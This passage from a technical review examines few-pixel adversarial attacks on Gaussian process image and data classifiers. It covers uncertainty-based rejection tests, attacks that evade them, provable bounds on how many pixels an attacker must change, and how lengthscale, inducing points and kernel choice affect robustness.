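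But the image under attack is usually not in the training set. The last column of the table describes a test image with only one training image near enough to matter, at a squared distance of 40. The attacker switches five pixels, and each switch increases the distance.

| Lengthscale | Similarity to the original after five switches | Highest variance for an altered training image | Variance for the test image, before → after |
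|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.46 → 0.50 |

At a lengthscale of 8, changing five pixels hardly affects the similarity, and the test image's variance rises only from 0.46 to 0.50. An unaltered digit at a squared distance of 60 from its nearest training image would have a variance of 0.61. Any threshold high enough to accept that digit would also accept the altered image.

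At a lengthscale of 1, the altered image has little similarity to the original, but the original already had almost none to the training image. The variance was therefore near its maximum before the attack, and changing pixels can hardly raise it. A short lengthscale makes the variance sensitive to changed pixels only if natural test images are very close to the training images. In a real training set, many images together reduce the variance, so the actual figures depend on the data.

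An attack can even lower the variance, so a low variance is no evidence that the predicted class is correct. In regression, the variance depends on where the training images are, not on their labels. If the five switched pixels add parts of strokes that the target-class images share, the altered image moves closer to those images. In the example with a lengthscale of 8, reducing the squared distance from 40 to 35 lowers the variance from 0.46 to 0.42.

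Rejecting unusual scores has a similar weakness, because an attack that stops at the percentile threshold used by Smith and colleagues gives the image a score that is normal for the target class.

### A rejection test that its authors withdrew

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse and colleagues rejected inputs whose variance or score was outside a 95% range for unaltered data. They tested this on inputs altered by GPJM, the greedy attack that changes one pixel or feature at a time.

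| Task | Unaltered inputs rejected | Altered inputs rejected | Altered inputs that the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 8.1% | 96.6% | 61.0% |
| 1 or 9 | 8.9% | 29.8% | 2.6% |
| 3 or 8 | 0.4% | 0% | 27.1% |
| Malicious PDF files | 11.0% | 0% | 32.5% |

The rejection rates include altered inputs that the classifier still labelled correctly. For spam, this makes little difference, because even if the classifier got every accepted email wrong, the test would have stopped about 94% of the successful attacks, assuming that both columns cover the same emails. For ones and nines, only 2.6% of the altered images fooled the classifier, so the 29.8% rejection rate is almost no help in estimating how many successful attacks the test stopped. For threes and eights and for PDF files, the test rejected nothing, so it stopped no successful attacks.

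The spam attacks may have been easier to detect because they changed more of the input. Successful ones changed about 12% of the features on average, compared with 0.4% of the pixels for images of threes and eights.

The classifier itself may also help explain the result for threes and eights. Another table gives an average latent value of about 10⁻⁸ for unaltered threes and eights, and 3.5 for ones and nines. The text calls these values scores, but the table's caption calls them variances. If they are scores, the unaltered threes and eights probably had almost no similarity to the training images. The variance would then have been close to its maximum before the attack, as in the top row of the previous table.

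The test also failed against attacks that minimise the L2 size of the change. Grosse and colleagues made these attacks using neural networks and tried them on the Gaussian process. The test rejected at most 0.2% of them.

The paper was withdrawn in January 2019. The withdrawal notice says that the reasoning was incomplete and that a modified attack can break the thresholds. It mentions no errors in measurements such as the average number of pixels changed.

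### Attacks that keep the uncertainty low

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, describe the modified attack. It makes what they call high-confidence, low-uncertainty examples by finding the change δ with the smallest L2 size that satisfies two conditions:

- the classifier's confidence in the wrong class at x + δ is above 0.95;
- its uncertainty at x + δ is no higher than at the original image x.

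Any test that accepts the original image and rejects images only for high variance must then accept the altered image too. A test could also reject images with unusually low variance, but the attacker could add a lower limit on the variance to the attack's conditions.

Grosse and colleagues tried the attack on Gaussian process classifiers for spam, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items. They trained each classifier on only 750 examples. They report a success rate of 100%, although the confidence often ended at about 0.948, just below the target.

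The attacker could keep the uncertainty low with little or no increase in the average size of the change. For threes and eights, the average was 0.029 without the uncertainty condition and 0.030 with it. For ones and nines, it was 0.053 either way. The largest relative increase was for spam, from 0.006 to 0.008.

The altered inputs also fooled Bayesian neural networks that were not used to make them. These networks misclassified many of the inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty, and classified some correctly with low confidence. A standard attack developed on an ordinary network had produced the opposite pattern, with more uncertainty about the mistakes. An attacker may therefore be able to evade a rejection test without access to the classifier that uses it.

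Work on neural networks had already shown that detectors should be tested against attacks that target them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that an uncertainty test caught 96% of altered digits from two simple attacks, one of them JSMA, which changes few pixels. An attack designed to get past the test succeeded 98% of the time.

Feng and colleagues also re-examined *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), in which Smith and Gal reported promising results for a test based on uncertainty. After Feng and colleagues corrected errors in the code, the test did no better than chance.

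In their own experiments, they mixed equal numbers of clean and altered digits, rejected the most uncertain ones first and measured accuracy on the rest. Averaged over all rejection rates, a perfect test would score 87.5% and random rejection 50%. When the attack targeted both the label and the uncertainty, three common approximate methods scored only 18% to 27%, because they tended to reject the clean images first. Networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60%, so their uncertainty gave some information about the attack, but not enough for a reliable defence.

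An attacker can also raise the uncertainty to make a classifier reject good images. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that raising the uncertainty was easier than lowering it. A rejection test may therefore give attackers a new way to disrupt the system.

These experiments do not show whether an attacker can keep the uncertainty low while changing only five pixels. The attack by Grosse and colleagues limits the L2 size of the change and may alter every pixel slightly. They say restricting it to a subset of the features would be straightforward, but they did not try it. Requiring low uncertainty can only rule out sets of pixels that would otherwise work, so rejecting uncertain inputs might still raise the number of pixels an attacker must change.

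An evaluator who has the trained classifier can check directly whether its uncertainty reveals the attack. With 1,000 training images, computing one variance takes about a million multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, checking the variance for every pair of switched pixels in a 784-pixel image takes about five minutes. It takes less time if the evaluator first discards the pairs that don't change the class.

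### A variance that is too small

A rejection test also relies on the variance being a reasonable measure of uncertainty. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) argues that the RBF kernel makes the variance unrealistically small. Under this kernel, functions are assumed to be so smooth that their values in any small region determine their values everywhere else. Data from one part of the input space can therefore reduce the variance in places with no data.

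They illustrate this with two inputs that range from −2 to 2 and training points only where both are between 1 and 2. At a lengthscale of 2, the variance is essentially zero even where both inputs are between 0 and 1. With Matérn kernels, which assume less smoothness, the variance rises quickly outside the region with data.

For a single input between a and b, with no noise and v = 1, Karvonen and Oates prove that the variance is never more than

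2 · (√2(b − a)/l)²ⁿ / n!

where n is the number of training points. Their positions don't matter. If the interval has a length of 1 and the lengthscale is 2, five training points keep the variance below 0.0006 everywhere in the interval, even if they are all crowded together at one end.

The result is harder to apply to images. With more than one input, the corresponding limit requires the training set to contain a complete grid of points. For the 43-pixel digits, a grid with only two grey levels per pixel would contain almost nine trillion images. Another theorem needs no grid and allows for noise, but it assumes an endless supply of training images that fill some region of the input space.

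Digits do not fill such a region if some pixel, perhaps in a corner, is black in every training image. Karvonen and Oates prove that the variance then cannot shrink to zero for an image where that pixel is not black. A white speck there multiplies every similarity by exp(−1/(2l²)), so the one-pixel formula gives a variance of at least v(1 − exp(−1/l²)), however many training images there are. This minimum is 63% of v at a lengthscale of 1, but only 1.6% at a lengthscale of 8.

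Karvonen and Oates also say that the RBF kernel is far less dangerous when the model allows for noise, as the Laplace approximation in effect does, so their theorems do not show that a digit classifier's variance is too small. But a rejection test assumes that low variance means there are training images nearby, and the theorems show that this is not guaranteed. Tuning the lengthscale does not solve the problem, because a lengthscale that slows the fall in variance near the data also slows it everywhere else. Karvonen and Oates suggest a Matérn kernel as a default, but did not test whether it makes altered images easier to reject.

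### What a rejection test must show

A rejection test counts as a defence only if it works against an attacker who knows about it. Feng and colleagues recommend designing attacks that target both the predicted class and the uncertainty estimate. An attacker limited to a few pixels would search for changes that alter the predicted class while keeping the variance and score within the accepted ranges.

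The evaluator should set the thresholds on unaltered images that the classifier did not train on, and report how many such images the test rejects. Without that number, a test that rejects almost everything could look perfect. The detection rate should cover only altered images that would have fooled the classifier without the test.

The most useful comparison is between how many pixels an attacker must change with the test and without it. Suppose five changed pixels are enough for a typical image without the test and nine are needed with it. If the test rejects 5% of unaltered images, the defender can weigh those rejections against the four extra pixels. If five pixels were still enough with the test, it would not protect a typical image, even if it caught every image made by an attack that ignores the variance.

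A failed attack is not enough evidence either. For Bayesian neural networks, Feng and colleagues advise trying again with larger changes allowed. If the attack then succeeds, they recommend checking for misleading gradients. If it still fails, they suggest attacking an ordinary network whose parameters come from the Bayesian one.

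## Proving how many pixels an attacker must change

Ruling out every two-pixel attack requires a proof that covers all images and all ways of changing two pixels. Smith and colleagues give a method for such proofs for two-class Gaussian processes with an RBF kernel, and call the result the adversarial bound.

For each pixel, the method calculates an upper limit on how far changing that pixel alone can move the score. It then adds these limits, largest first, until the total reaches the gap between the two confidence thresholds, which are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training images' scores. Suppose the gap is 3 and the largest limits are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9. Changing two pixels can move the score by at most 2.6, so an attacker must change at least three to cause a confident misclassification.

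The exact effect of a pixel over all possible images is too hard to compute, so each step of the method replaces a hard calculation with an easier one whose answer is at least as large. The resulting limits on a pixel's effect may be too high but never too low. An attacker must therefore change at least the proved number of pixels, and may need to change more.

The adversarial bound covers every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, including images that are new to the classifier. Most earlier guarantees covered only a small region around a particular image.

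### The largest change from one pixel

Suppose an attacker changes pixel j from grey level u to grey level w. With an RBF kernel, the input's similarity to training image i is a factor for pixel j multiplied by a factor rᵢ for all the other pixels together. The change in the score is therefore

Σ αᵢ rᵢ [q(w − x_ij) − q(u − x_ij)], with q(z) = exp(−z²/2l²)

It is hard to find the largest value of this sum, because u, w and the other pixels affect every term. Smith and colleagues instead take the training images one at a time. For each one, they find the grey levels u and w that make αᵢ[q(w − x_ij) − q(u − x_ij)] as large as possible, and call this largest value βᵢ. No search is necessary, because q falls steadily as the pixel moves away from its value in the training image. The best grey levels are always that value or one end of the pixel's range. The change in the score can then never be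 more than

Σ βᵢ rᵢ

This step is valid because the rᵢ are never negative and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of its terms' maxima. Pixel j no longer appears, leaving a weighted sum of RBF kernels over the other pixels.

The step also makes the limit too high, because different training images may need different grey levels to reach their largest values, but the real pixel has only one starting level and one final level. For example, two training images both have a weight of 1 and differ only in pixel j, which is black in the first and white in the second. The lengthscale is 1, and the input matches both images in all other pixels. Brightening pixel j from black makes the input more similar to the second image but less similar to the first, so the score rises by at most 0.158, at mid-grey. Calculated separately, the largest rise is 0.393 for the second image, when the pixel turns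 white, and 0 for the first, when it stays black. The limit is the sum of these, 0.393, which is about two and a half times the true value.

The calculation for brightening a pixel has to be repeated for darkening it, which only requires reversing the signs of all the weights.

### Slicing the pixel's range

To tighten the limit, Smith and colleagues divide the pixel's range into slices, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Any change to the pixel starts in one slice, crosses zero or more whole slices and ends in the same slice or a later one. When a change crosses a whole slice, its start and end within that slice are fixed, so the method uses the actual change in each training image's similarity. The method still searches for each training image's best grey levels separately, but only in the first and last slices.

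The most harmful change could start and end in any slice, so the method has to check every run of neighbouring slices and keep the highest limit. Three slices have six such runs, ten have 55, and a hundred have 5,050. In the example with two training images, the limit falls towards the true value of 0.158 as follows.

| Slices | Runs to check | Limit on the change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.393 |
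| 2 | 3 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.339 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 0.163 |

Two slices don't help here, because no run includes a slice that the pixel has to cross completely.

Smith and colleagues illustrate slicing with four training points spaced along the axis of one input, each with a weight of +1 and little overlap between their kernels. An attacker who changes this input can raise the score by at most about 1, by moving from an empty region to one of the points. Without slicing, the method adds up the largest increase for each point and gets a limit of 4. With three slices, the limit is less than 1.5 for a change that starts in the first slice and ends in the last. Such a change has to leave the first slice at its upper edge, where the similarity to the first point is already close to zero, so that point can add almost nothing. This limit covers only one run of consecutive slices,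 and the other five runs need checking too.

The illustration works only if the lengthscale is much shorter than the input's range. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a lengthscale of 2, switching a pixel reduces a similarity by at most 12%, so the four kernels would overlap almost completely.

Because the number of runs grows with the square of the number of slices, Smith and colleagues save time by starting with few slices. They then use more slices only for the runs with the highest limits, a step they call enhancement.

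### Finding the peak over the other pixels

The sum Σ βᵢ rᵢ still depends on all the other pixels, and the proof needs a limit that holds whatever their values are. With only two or three other inputs, one can evaluate the sum at every point of a regular grid. The true peak will probably lie between grid points, so the method increases the highest value on the grid by a safety factor:

exp(s²d / 8l²)

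Here s is the spacing of the grid and d is the number of inputs it covers. No point is further than s√d/2 from the nearest grid point. The grid misses the most when all the kernels are centred on the same point, as far as possible from the grid points, and the safety factor corrects for that case. With three inputs, a spacing of 0.5 and a lengthscale of 2, the safety factor adds only 2.4%.

A grid over a whole image would have too many points to be feasible. Even for the reduced images of threes and fives, a grid with just two grey levels for each of the other 42 pixels would have 4.4 trillion points.

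Smith and colleagues therefore use principal component analysis to project the training images onto the few directions along which they vary most, and place the grid in this smaller space. Projection never moves two points further apart, so every similarity stays the same or increases. If all the weights βᵢ are positive or zero, the peak of the projected sum is then at least as high as the true peak.

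The method ignores any differences along the discarded directions, which can make its limit looser. Suppose two training images have weights of 1, a squared distance of 40 between them and a lengthscale of 2. The true peak of their sum is 1.01, because no input can be close to both. If the images differ only along discarded directions, the method treats them as the same point and the limit becomes 2.

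Projection is not valid for negative weights, because moving a negatively weighted image closer would lower the sum. Negative weights appear only with slicing, when a change that crosses a slice reduces a training image's contribution. Setting them to zero gives a valid limit but loses much of the benefit of slicing. Smith and colleagues instead pair each negative kernel with the nearest positive one before projecting. They prove that a single positive kernel, placed at the peak of the pair's sum with the same height, is never lower than that sum.

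For example, when two kernels with a lengthscale of 2 and weights of 1 and −0.5 are centred a squared distance of 8 apart, their sum peaks at 0.84. The peak is slightly past the centre of the positive kernel, on the side away from the negative one. Replacing both with a positive kernel of height 0.84 gives a tighter bound than ignoring the negative one, which would leave a height of 1. The bound depends on which kernels the method pairs, and Smith and colleagues say better pairing could tighten it.

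### From one pixel to several

Once every pixel has a limit, the method sorts the limits from largest to smallest and adds them up. The guarantee is the number of pixels at which the total first reaches the gap between the thresholds. (The formal statement of this step tells the reader to stop when the total is below the gap, but the proof uses the first total that reaches it.)

The limits can be added even though the pixels' effects interact. Each limit holds for every starting image, including one in which the attacker has already changed other pixels. An attack on five pixels can be treated as five one-pixel changes in a row, each within its limit.

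But this makes the total too high if the worst starting image varies from pixel to pixel. After an attacker changes the first pixel in the most harmful way, changing the second may have little effect.

A tighter method would slice the ranges of two pixels together and consider paths that change both. In the 2019 version of their paper, Smith and colleagues tried this on a problem with three inputs, using a lengthscale of 2 and 200 training points in two clusters. They proved that changing two inputs could move the score by no more than 3.94, which is less than the 3.97 gap between the thresholds, so an attacker must change all three. With a bound 1% higher, they could have guaranteed only that an attacker must change at least two. In a million random changes to two inputs, the score moved by at most 3.49.

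This approach is too slow to be practical for images. With D pixels and S slices, the running time grows roughly as DS² when the method treats pixels separately and as D²S⁴ when it treats them in pairs.

### How close the proofs come to the truth

In the artificial problem with eight inputs described earlier, the gap is 0.321. An attacker must change at least two inputs, because the proved limit for one is only 0.220. The limits for two inputs could total as much as 0.440, which exceeds the gap, so we cannot prove from the 0.220 limit alone that an attacker needs three.

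The true minimum may still be three. The largest score change that the brute-force search found from altering one input was 0.144. If no larger change exists, two inputs can move the score by at most 0.288, which is less than the gap. But a search can miss the largest change, so proving this way that two inputs are not enough would require a proved one-input limit below 0.1605, half the gap.

On credit application data, the guarantee was useful only with slicing. Smith and colleagues trained a classifier on 400 applications with 14 inputs each, using a lengthscale of 2. They replaced the training set with four artificial points, called inducing points. The classifier was 80% accurate, and the gap between its thresholds was 2.132.

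| Slices | Limit for one input | Inputs an attacker must change | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | at least 1 | 49 seconds |
| 4 | 2.23 | at least 1 | 44 seconds |
| 6 | 2.08 | at least 2 | 53 seconds |
| 10 | 1.97 | at least 2 | 53 seconds |
| 100 | 1.88 | at least 2 | 335 seconds |

A guarantee that an attacker must change at least one input offers no protection, since every attack does that. Six slices were enough to bring the limit below the gap. Using a hundred slices instead of ten took six times as long and lowered the limit by only 0.09.

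More slices could not have raised the guarantee to three inputs. Smith and colleagues tested five million pairs of points that differed in one, two or three inputs, and found that changing two could fool this classifier, which matches the proved minimum. So two is the true minimum if the attacker can choose any values within the inputs' ranges. But some of the 14 inputs are categories, and an applicant limited to real categories may have fewer options.

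The method also allows a comparison with logistic regression, for which adding up the sorted weights gives the number directly.

| Task | Inputs | Guarantee for the Gaussian process | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5, from 8 × 8 images | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| Credit applications (100 training points) | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Forged banknotes | 4 | 2, at some lengthscales | 1 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 1 | 1 |

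In the task with threes and fives, the Gaussian process had a lengthscale of 2 and 100 training images. It had a better guarantee than logistic regression and was also more accurate (over 80% against about 70%). The lead in accuracy may depend on the sample or the settings, because the 2019 version of the paper also describes a logistic regression that reached 84.5% on the same kind of task. The pixel counts may understate the Gaussian process's advantage, because its count of three is a lower bound, while the count of two for logistic regression is exact or nearly so.

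The method can fail to give a useful guarantee. On the spam data, both classifiers were over 85% accurate, but the method could not rule out that changing a single feature would cause a confident misclassification.

The line-search attack fooled the classifier of zeros and ones by changing five pixels, and the proof shows that any attack on it must change at least three. A tighter proof or a stronger attack might narrow this gap, but the two numbers also apply to different sets of images. The attack started from 470 real test digits, while the proof covers every possible pattern of grey levels, including ones that look like noise. Even if no real digit is vulnerable to a change of four pixels, some meaningless pattern might be, and then no proof of this kind could raise the minimum to five.

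### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only confident misclassifications. Even with a three-pixel guarantee, an image close to the decision boundary can still change class when one pixel changes.

An evaluator can use the same limits to check an individual image. An image with a score of f can change class only once the limits add up to at least the absolute value of f. In the credit example, an application with a score of 2 needs at least two changes, since one input can move the score by no more than 1.88. For an application with a score of 1, one change might be enough. The same must be true of many applications, because the thresholds are only 2.132 apart.

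The method applies to two-class problems. With more classes, a class's probability can fall even when its own score rises, if another class's score rises more. Smith and colleagues suggest calculating limits for every class's score in each slice and then working out the effect on the probabilities, but they leave this for future work.

A partial solution exists for a classifier that scores each class separately with the same kernel and picks the class with the highest score. The difference between two classes' scores is then another weighted sum of that kernel, so the method can bound how much each pixel can change it. Ten digits give 45 pairs of classes to check. This would show how many pixels an attacker must change to reverse the ranking of two classes, but not how confident the classifier would be.

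The only property of Gaussian processes that the method uses is the form of the score. It therefore also works for an SVM with an RBF kernel, where the constant b is the same before and after a change and cancels out. Smith and colleagues extend the method to other kernels that depend only on the distance between two images by approximating them with sums of RBF kernels, though the guarantee was weaker for the one they tried.

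Each training point adds its own worst case to the sum, so the bound gets looser as the training set grows. This is one reason for using inducing points. The method can handle hundreds of inputs, which is enough for small greyscale digits but far too few for a typical photograph. With 14 inputs and 100 slices, it took 335 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the 475 pixels of the full-resolution zeros and ones would take about three hours.

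No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have extended the adversarial bound to more classes or larger images. Smith and colleagues published their code as two Python modules, so an evaluator can run the method on a new classifier without reimplementing it.

### Guarantees for a single image

A different kind of guarantee applies to a region around one image. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) calculates the lowest and highest probability that the classifier gives to a class anywhere in that region. If the lowest probability of class +1 is above 50%, no attack inside the region can change the prediction.

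The region is a box, meaning each pixel has its own permitted range. Inside the box, the squared distance to each training image has a minimum and a maximum. Between these, the kernel's exponential curve lies below one straight line and above another. For example, at a lengthscale of 4, freeing five pixels might let the squared distance vary from 10 to 15, and the upper line is then at most about 0.002 above the curve.

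The method gets a lower limit on the score by using the lower line for training images with positive weights and the upper line for those with negative weights. The resulting expression is easy to minimise because the squared distance is a sum of one term per pixel. A similar but slower calculation gives limits on the posterior variance, and the limits on the score and variance together give limits on the probability.

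If these limits are too far apart to settle the question, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation for each half. It discards any piece that cannot contain the lowest probability and keeps dividing the rest. Blaas and colleagues prove that this procedure, called branch and bound, reaches any chosen precision in a finite number of steps. An evaluator can stop early because the limits are valid at every stage.

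Unlike the adversarial bound, this method takes the variance into account and handles more than two classes. It can get as close to the exact answer as the evaluator likes. But the result applies only to the chosen image and region, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change. Dividing the range of each of ten pixels into four parts gives more than a million boxes.

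For this reason, Blaas and colleagues changed only a few chosen pixels in their digit experiments and held the rest fixed. For an 8, they used ten pixels chosen by SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image. For a 3, they used a classifier with a separate lengthscale for each pixel and chose the three pixels with the shortest lengthscales. In both cases, the method found changes that made the classifier assign the digit to the other class. A gradient attack by Grosse and colleagues, restricted to the same pixels, failed on both digits even when it could use any grey level, so someone relying on it would have wrongly judged those pixels safe.

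An evaluator can also use a region of this kind to prove that changing a given number of pixels is not enough to fool the classifier. If two chosen pixels can take any value from 0 to 1 and all the others stay fixed, the region contains every possible attack on that pair. If the evaluator proves for every pair that the classification stays the same throughout the region, then no two-pixel attack can succeed on this image. The proof covers all grey levels, unlike a search that tries only black and white.

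The later version of the work, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, uses images of digits with 14 × 14 pixels. Each image has 19,110 pairs of pixels, so checking every pair is manageable if each box takes a fraction of a second. There are about 1.2 million sets of three pixels, which may be too many to check.

In a two-class problem, the evaluator can save much of this time by leaving out the variance, since the sign of the score decides the class whatever the variance. According to the later version, limits on the score are straightforward to compute, while limits on the variance involve solving large optimisation problems.

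That version also adds the logistic link function, sparse approximations with inducing points, and more kernels, including the Matérn family. No version of the adversarial bound has been tested for most of these kernels.

Both versions measure how much each pixel matters by using regions where only that pixel can change. They compare the highest and lowest probabilities when the pixel is brightened with those when it is darkened. In a classifier for threes, fives and eights, this picked out a patch on the left of a 3, where white pixels would close the loops to form an 8. Whitening the patch lowered the probability of a 3 from 0.58 to 0.40.

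The later version then counted how many pixels an attacker following this ranking would have to change. It compared this with the count for a ranking from LIME, a widely used tool that explains predictions with a linear approximation. On all six images tested, attacks based on LIME needed more pixels, in some cases more than three times as many, which made the classifier look more robust than it was. The first ranking treats pixels one at a time, so even its smaller counts are not proven to be the minimum.

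### A limit on the probability of success

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack on a Gaussian process classifier succeeds. The limit depends on the size of the change, the kernel, and the distance between the two closest training images with different labels, but not on how the data are distributed. A designer can partly control the limit by changing the kernel's parameters. They report that an experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, confirmed the result.

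Relying on the closest pair has a practical drawback. A single mislabelled or ambiguous training image can be very close to an image of the other class, and that pair then determines the limit for the whole classifier.

An evaluator who measures changes by their L2 size can also apply the limit to attacks on a few pixels. In a greyscale image with values between 0 and 1, changing m pixels gives an L2 size of at most √m. A limit for changes of size 2.24 therefore covers every attack on five pixels, and one for changes of size 10 covers every attack on a hundred. But such a limit also has to cover changes of the same size spread over the whole image, so it may be much too pessimistic about attacks on a few pixels.

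A 2025 version of the paper, included in a publication list from ABCI, a Japanese computing facility for AI research, has a new title that refers to probabilistic models in general. Neither version's title or summary mentions a limit on the number of changed pixels, so the adversarial bound is the more direct tool for an evaluator who needs such a limit.

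## Choosing the classifier and its settings to make the attack harder

A designer can compare the adversarial bounds of several versions of a classifier before choosing one. Smith and colleagues suggest searching over the settings this way and weighing the guarantee against accuracy. Their experiments vary the lengthscale, the number of inducing points and the shape of the kernel.

### Lengthscale

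The experiment on full-resolution images of zeros and ones covered four lengthscales. The classifiers used 475 pixels, and four inducing points replaced the 1,000 training images.

| Lengthscale | Accuracy | Gap between the thresholds | Pixels an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 12.5 | at least 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.9 | at least 76 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 3.5 | at least 44 |
| 46.4 | 99% | 2.5 | at least 58 |

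Increasing the lengthscale from 2.2 to 10 improved both the accuracy and the guarantee on this task. The gap shrank by about 60%, which on its own would make the attack easier, but the limits on the effect of changing a single pixel shrank much more. For the most influential pixels, the average limit fell from over 0.8 to under 0.07.

There is no clear pattern above a lengthscale of 10. Smith and colleagues give one figure for each lengthscale and don't explain why the guarantee drops to 44 and then rises to 58, so the differences between the last three rows may not mean much.

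The lengthscale alone probably doesn't explain these large guarantees. The earlier classifier of zeros and ones, with a lengthscale of 4 and a kernel variance of 202, had a guarantee of only three pixels, and an attack fooled it by changing five. A classifier with four stored points roughly compares the input with a typical zero and a typical one. In the earlier example with two stored images of equal weight, an attacker had to change every pixel where the two images differed to reach an equally confident score for the other class. A typical zero and a typical one differ in dozens of pixels, so a guarantee of 76 is plausible here. With hundreds of stored images, the same lengthscale could give a much weaker guarantee.

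A simple calculation shows what a longer lengthscale does. Let P be the sum of the positive contributions to an image's score and N the total size of the negative ones, and suppose P is larger. If all pixel values are between 0 and 1, including those of the stored points, then changing one pixel multiplies each similarity by at least exp(−1/(2l²)) and at most exp(1/(2l²)). After m changes, P has shrunk at worst to P·exp(−m/2l²) and N has grown at worst to N·exp(m/2l²). The class therefore stays the same as long as

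m < l² ln(P/N)

With a lengthscale of 2 and a P three times as large as N, the right-hand side is 4.4, so an attacker must change at least five pixels. With a lengthscale of 8 and a P only 5% larger than N, the right-hand side is 3.1, so the attacker must change at least four.

A longer lengthscale increases l², but it also makes the input about equally similar to every training image, which tends to bring P and N closer together. The guarantee improves only if the first effect is larger. With a lengthscale of 1, P must be more than 7.4 times as large as N to guarantee even three pixels. (This is a guarantee for one image, and it covers any change of class, confident or not.)

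Longer lengthscales reduce accuracy only slightly on zeros and ones because those digits are easy to tell apart. On the reduced images of threes and fives, with 100 training images, accuracy was over 80% at a lengthscale of 2 but 68.5% at a lengthscale of 4 in another experiment.

A short lengthscale can also help. For the forged banknotes, which have only four inputs, the shortest lengthscale gave a more accurate classifier and a better guarantee than intermediate ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that changing an input may have moved the banknote away from all the training data, so the score fell back towards zero instead of reaching a confident value for the other class.

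For each task in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse and colleagues trained two classifiers with similar accuracy, one with a short lengthscale and one with a long one. They altered inputs to fool other models (neural networks, a linear SVM and a substitute Gaussian process), then checked which classifier still gave the right label. They conclude that short lengthscales are vulnerable to optimised attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes a wrong label, while long lengthscales are vulnerable to one-step attacks that shift every input by a large amount.

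One of the optimised attacks minimises the number of changed pixels, so this result is evidence for using a long lengthscale against few-pixel attacks, but it's weak. The attacks targeted other models, so we can't tell from them what an attacker who knows the weights could do. It's also unclear from the paper's figure how the few-pixel attack did, because the text and the caption contradict each other on whether positive numbers favour the short or the long lengthscale.

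Reducing the lengthscale from 8 to 1 lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for threes and eights (from 97.1% to 93.4%) and by 1.2 points for ones and nines. For two pairs of digits from photographs of house numbers, a lengthscale of 8 was as accurate as 16 or slightly more so.

With a very short lengthscale, a classifier can label many inputs correctly only by default, so its accuracy can be misleading. On Drebin, a collection of Android apps, the classifier with a lengthscale of 0.5 was 94% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 54.4% when Grosse and colleagues had it reject any app with a score of zero. It had therefore labeled about 40% of the apps correctly by using the default for a score of zero, without relying on similar training examples. With a lengthscale of 1.9, accuracy was 94.8% with or without rejection.

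The lengthscale also affects how much an attacker can learn from the classifier's outputs. A short lengthscale generally made it easier to tell whether a particular image was in the training set, while a long one made it easier to estimate the lengthscale itself. In one case the estimate was 17.28 and the true value was 16. A designer therefore can't rely on either choice to keep the classifier's details secret.

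### Inducing points

With inducing points, the score is a sum over a handful of artificial points, each with its own weight. Smith and colleagues first compute the training images' scores, f̂, with the Laplace approximation. They then move the inducing points by gradient ascent to the positions that best explain these scores. The weights are

α = (K_uf K_fu / σ² + K_uu)⁻¹ K_uf f̂ / σ²

K_uu contains the similarities among the inducing points, K_uf contains the similarities between inducing points and training images, and K_fu is K_uf with its rows and columns swapped. These weights reproduce f̂ as closely as possible, subject to a penalty on complexity.

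On the credit data, with 400 training applications, 14 inputs and a lengthscale of 2, using fewer inducing points gave a better guarantee.

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Gap between the thresholds | Limit for one input | Inputs an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | at least 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | at least 2 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | at least 1 |
| 8 | 82% | 1.44 | 23.22 | at least 1 |
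| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.77 | at least 1 |

A search over five million pairs of points showed that with six or more inducing points, changing a single input could cause a confident misclassification, so the weak guarantees in the last three rows were not just the result of loose proofs. With two inducing points, accuracy was three percentage points lower, but the search found no way to cause such an error by changing fewer than three inputs.

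The result was similar for the threes and fives. With 1,000 training images and a lengthscale of 1, a classifier with two inducing points had a guarantee of three pixels and an accuracy of 78%. Using five inducing points raised the accuracy to over 90% but lowered the guarantee to two pixels.

Smith and colleagues suggest two reasons why more points weaken the guarantee. Each extra point makes the proven limit looser, as an extra training image does. The points also have to be closer together, which makes the score steeper between them. This steepness probably explains the limit of 70.77 in the last row, because nearby points that pull the score in opposite directions can get very large weights, like the two training images that differed in one pixel.

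The number of inducing points had almost the opposite effect when the classifier separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. With 500 training images, 33 pixels and a lengthscale of 4, they tried between 4 and 128 inducing points, and only the classifier with 128 reached a guarantee of two pixels. They think this is probably due in part to the positions of the points, which are chosen to fit the scores without accounting for robustness. Each class also contains five different digits, which a few points may not be enough to represent. Using fewer points may therefore not be better when the classes are this varied.

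Fewer points also make the proof faster. On the credit data, it took 208 seconds with two inducing points and 717 seconds with ten.

### The exponential kernel

Smith and colleagues compared the RBF kernel with the exponential kernel, v·exp(−‖x − x′‖/l), on 300 digits reduced to a quarter of their size. The classifiers used 35 pixels, a lengthscale of 4, a kernel variance of 3 and six inducing points.

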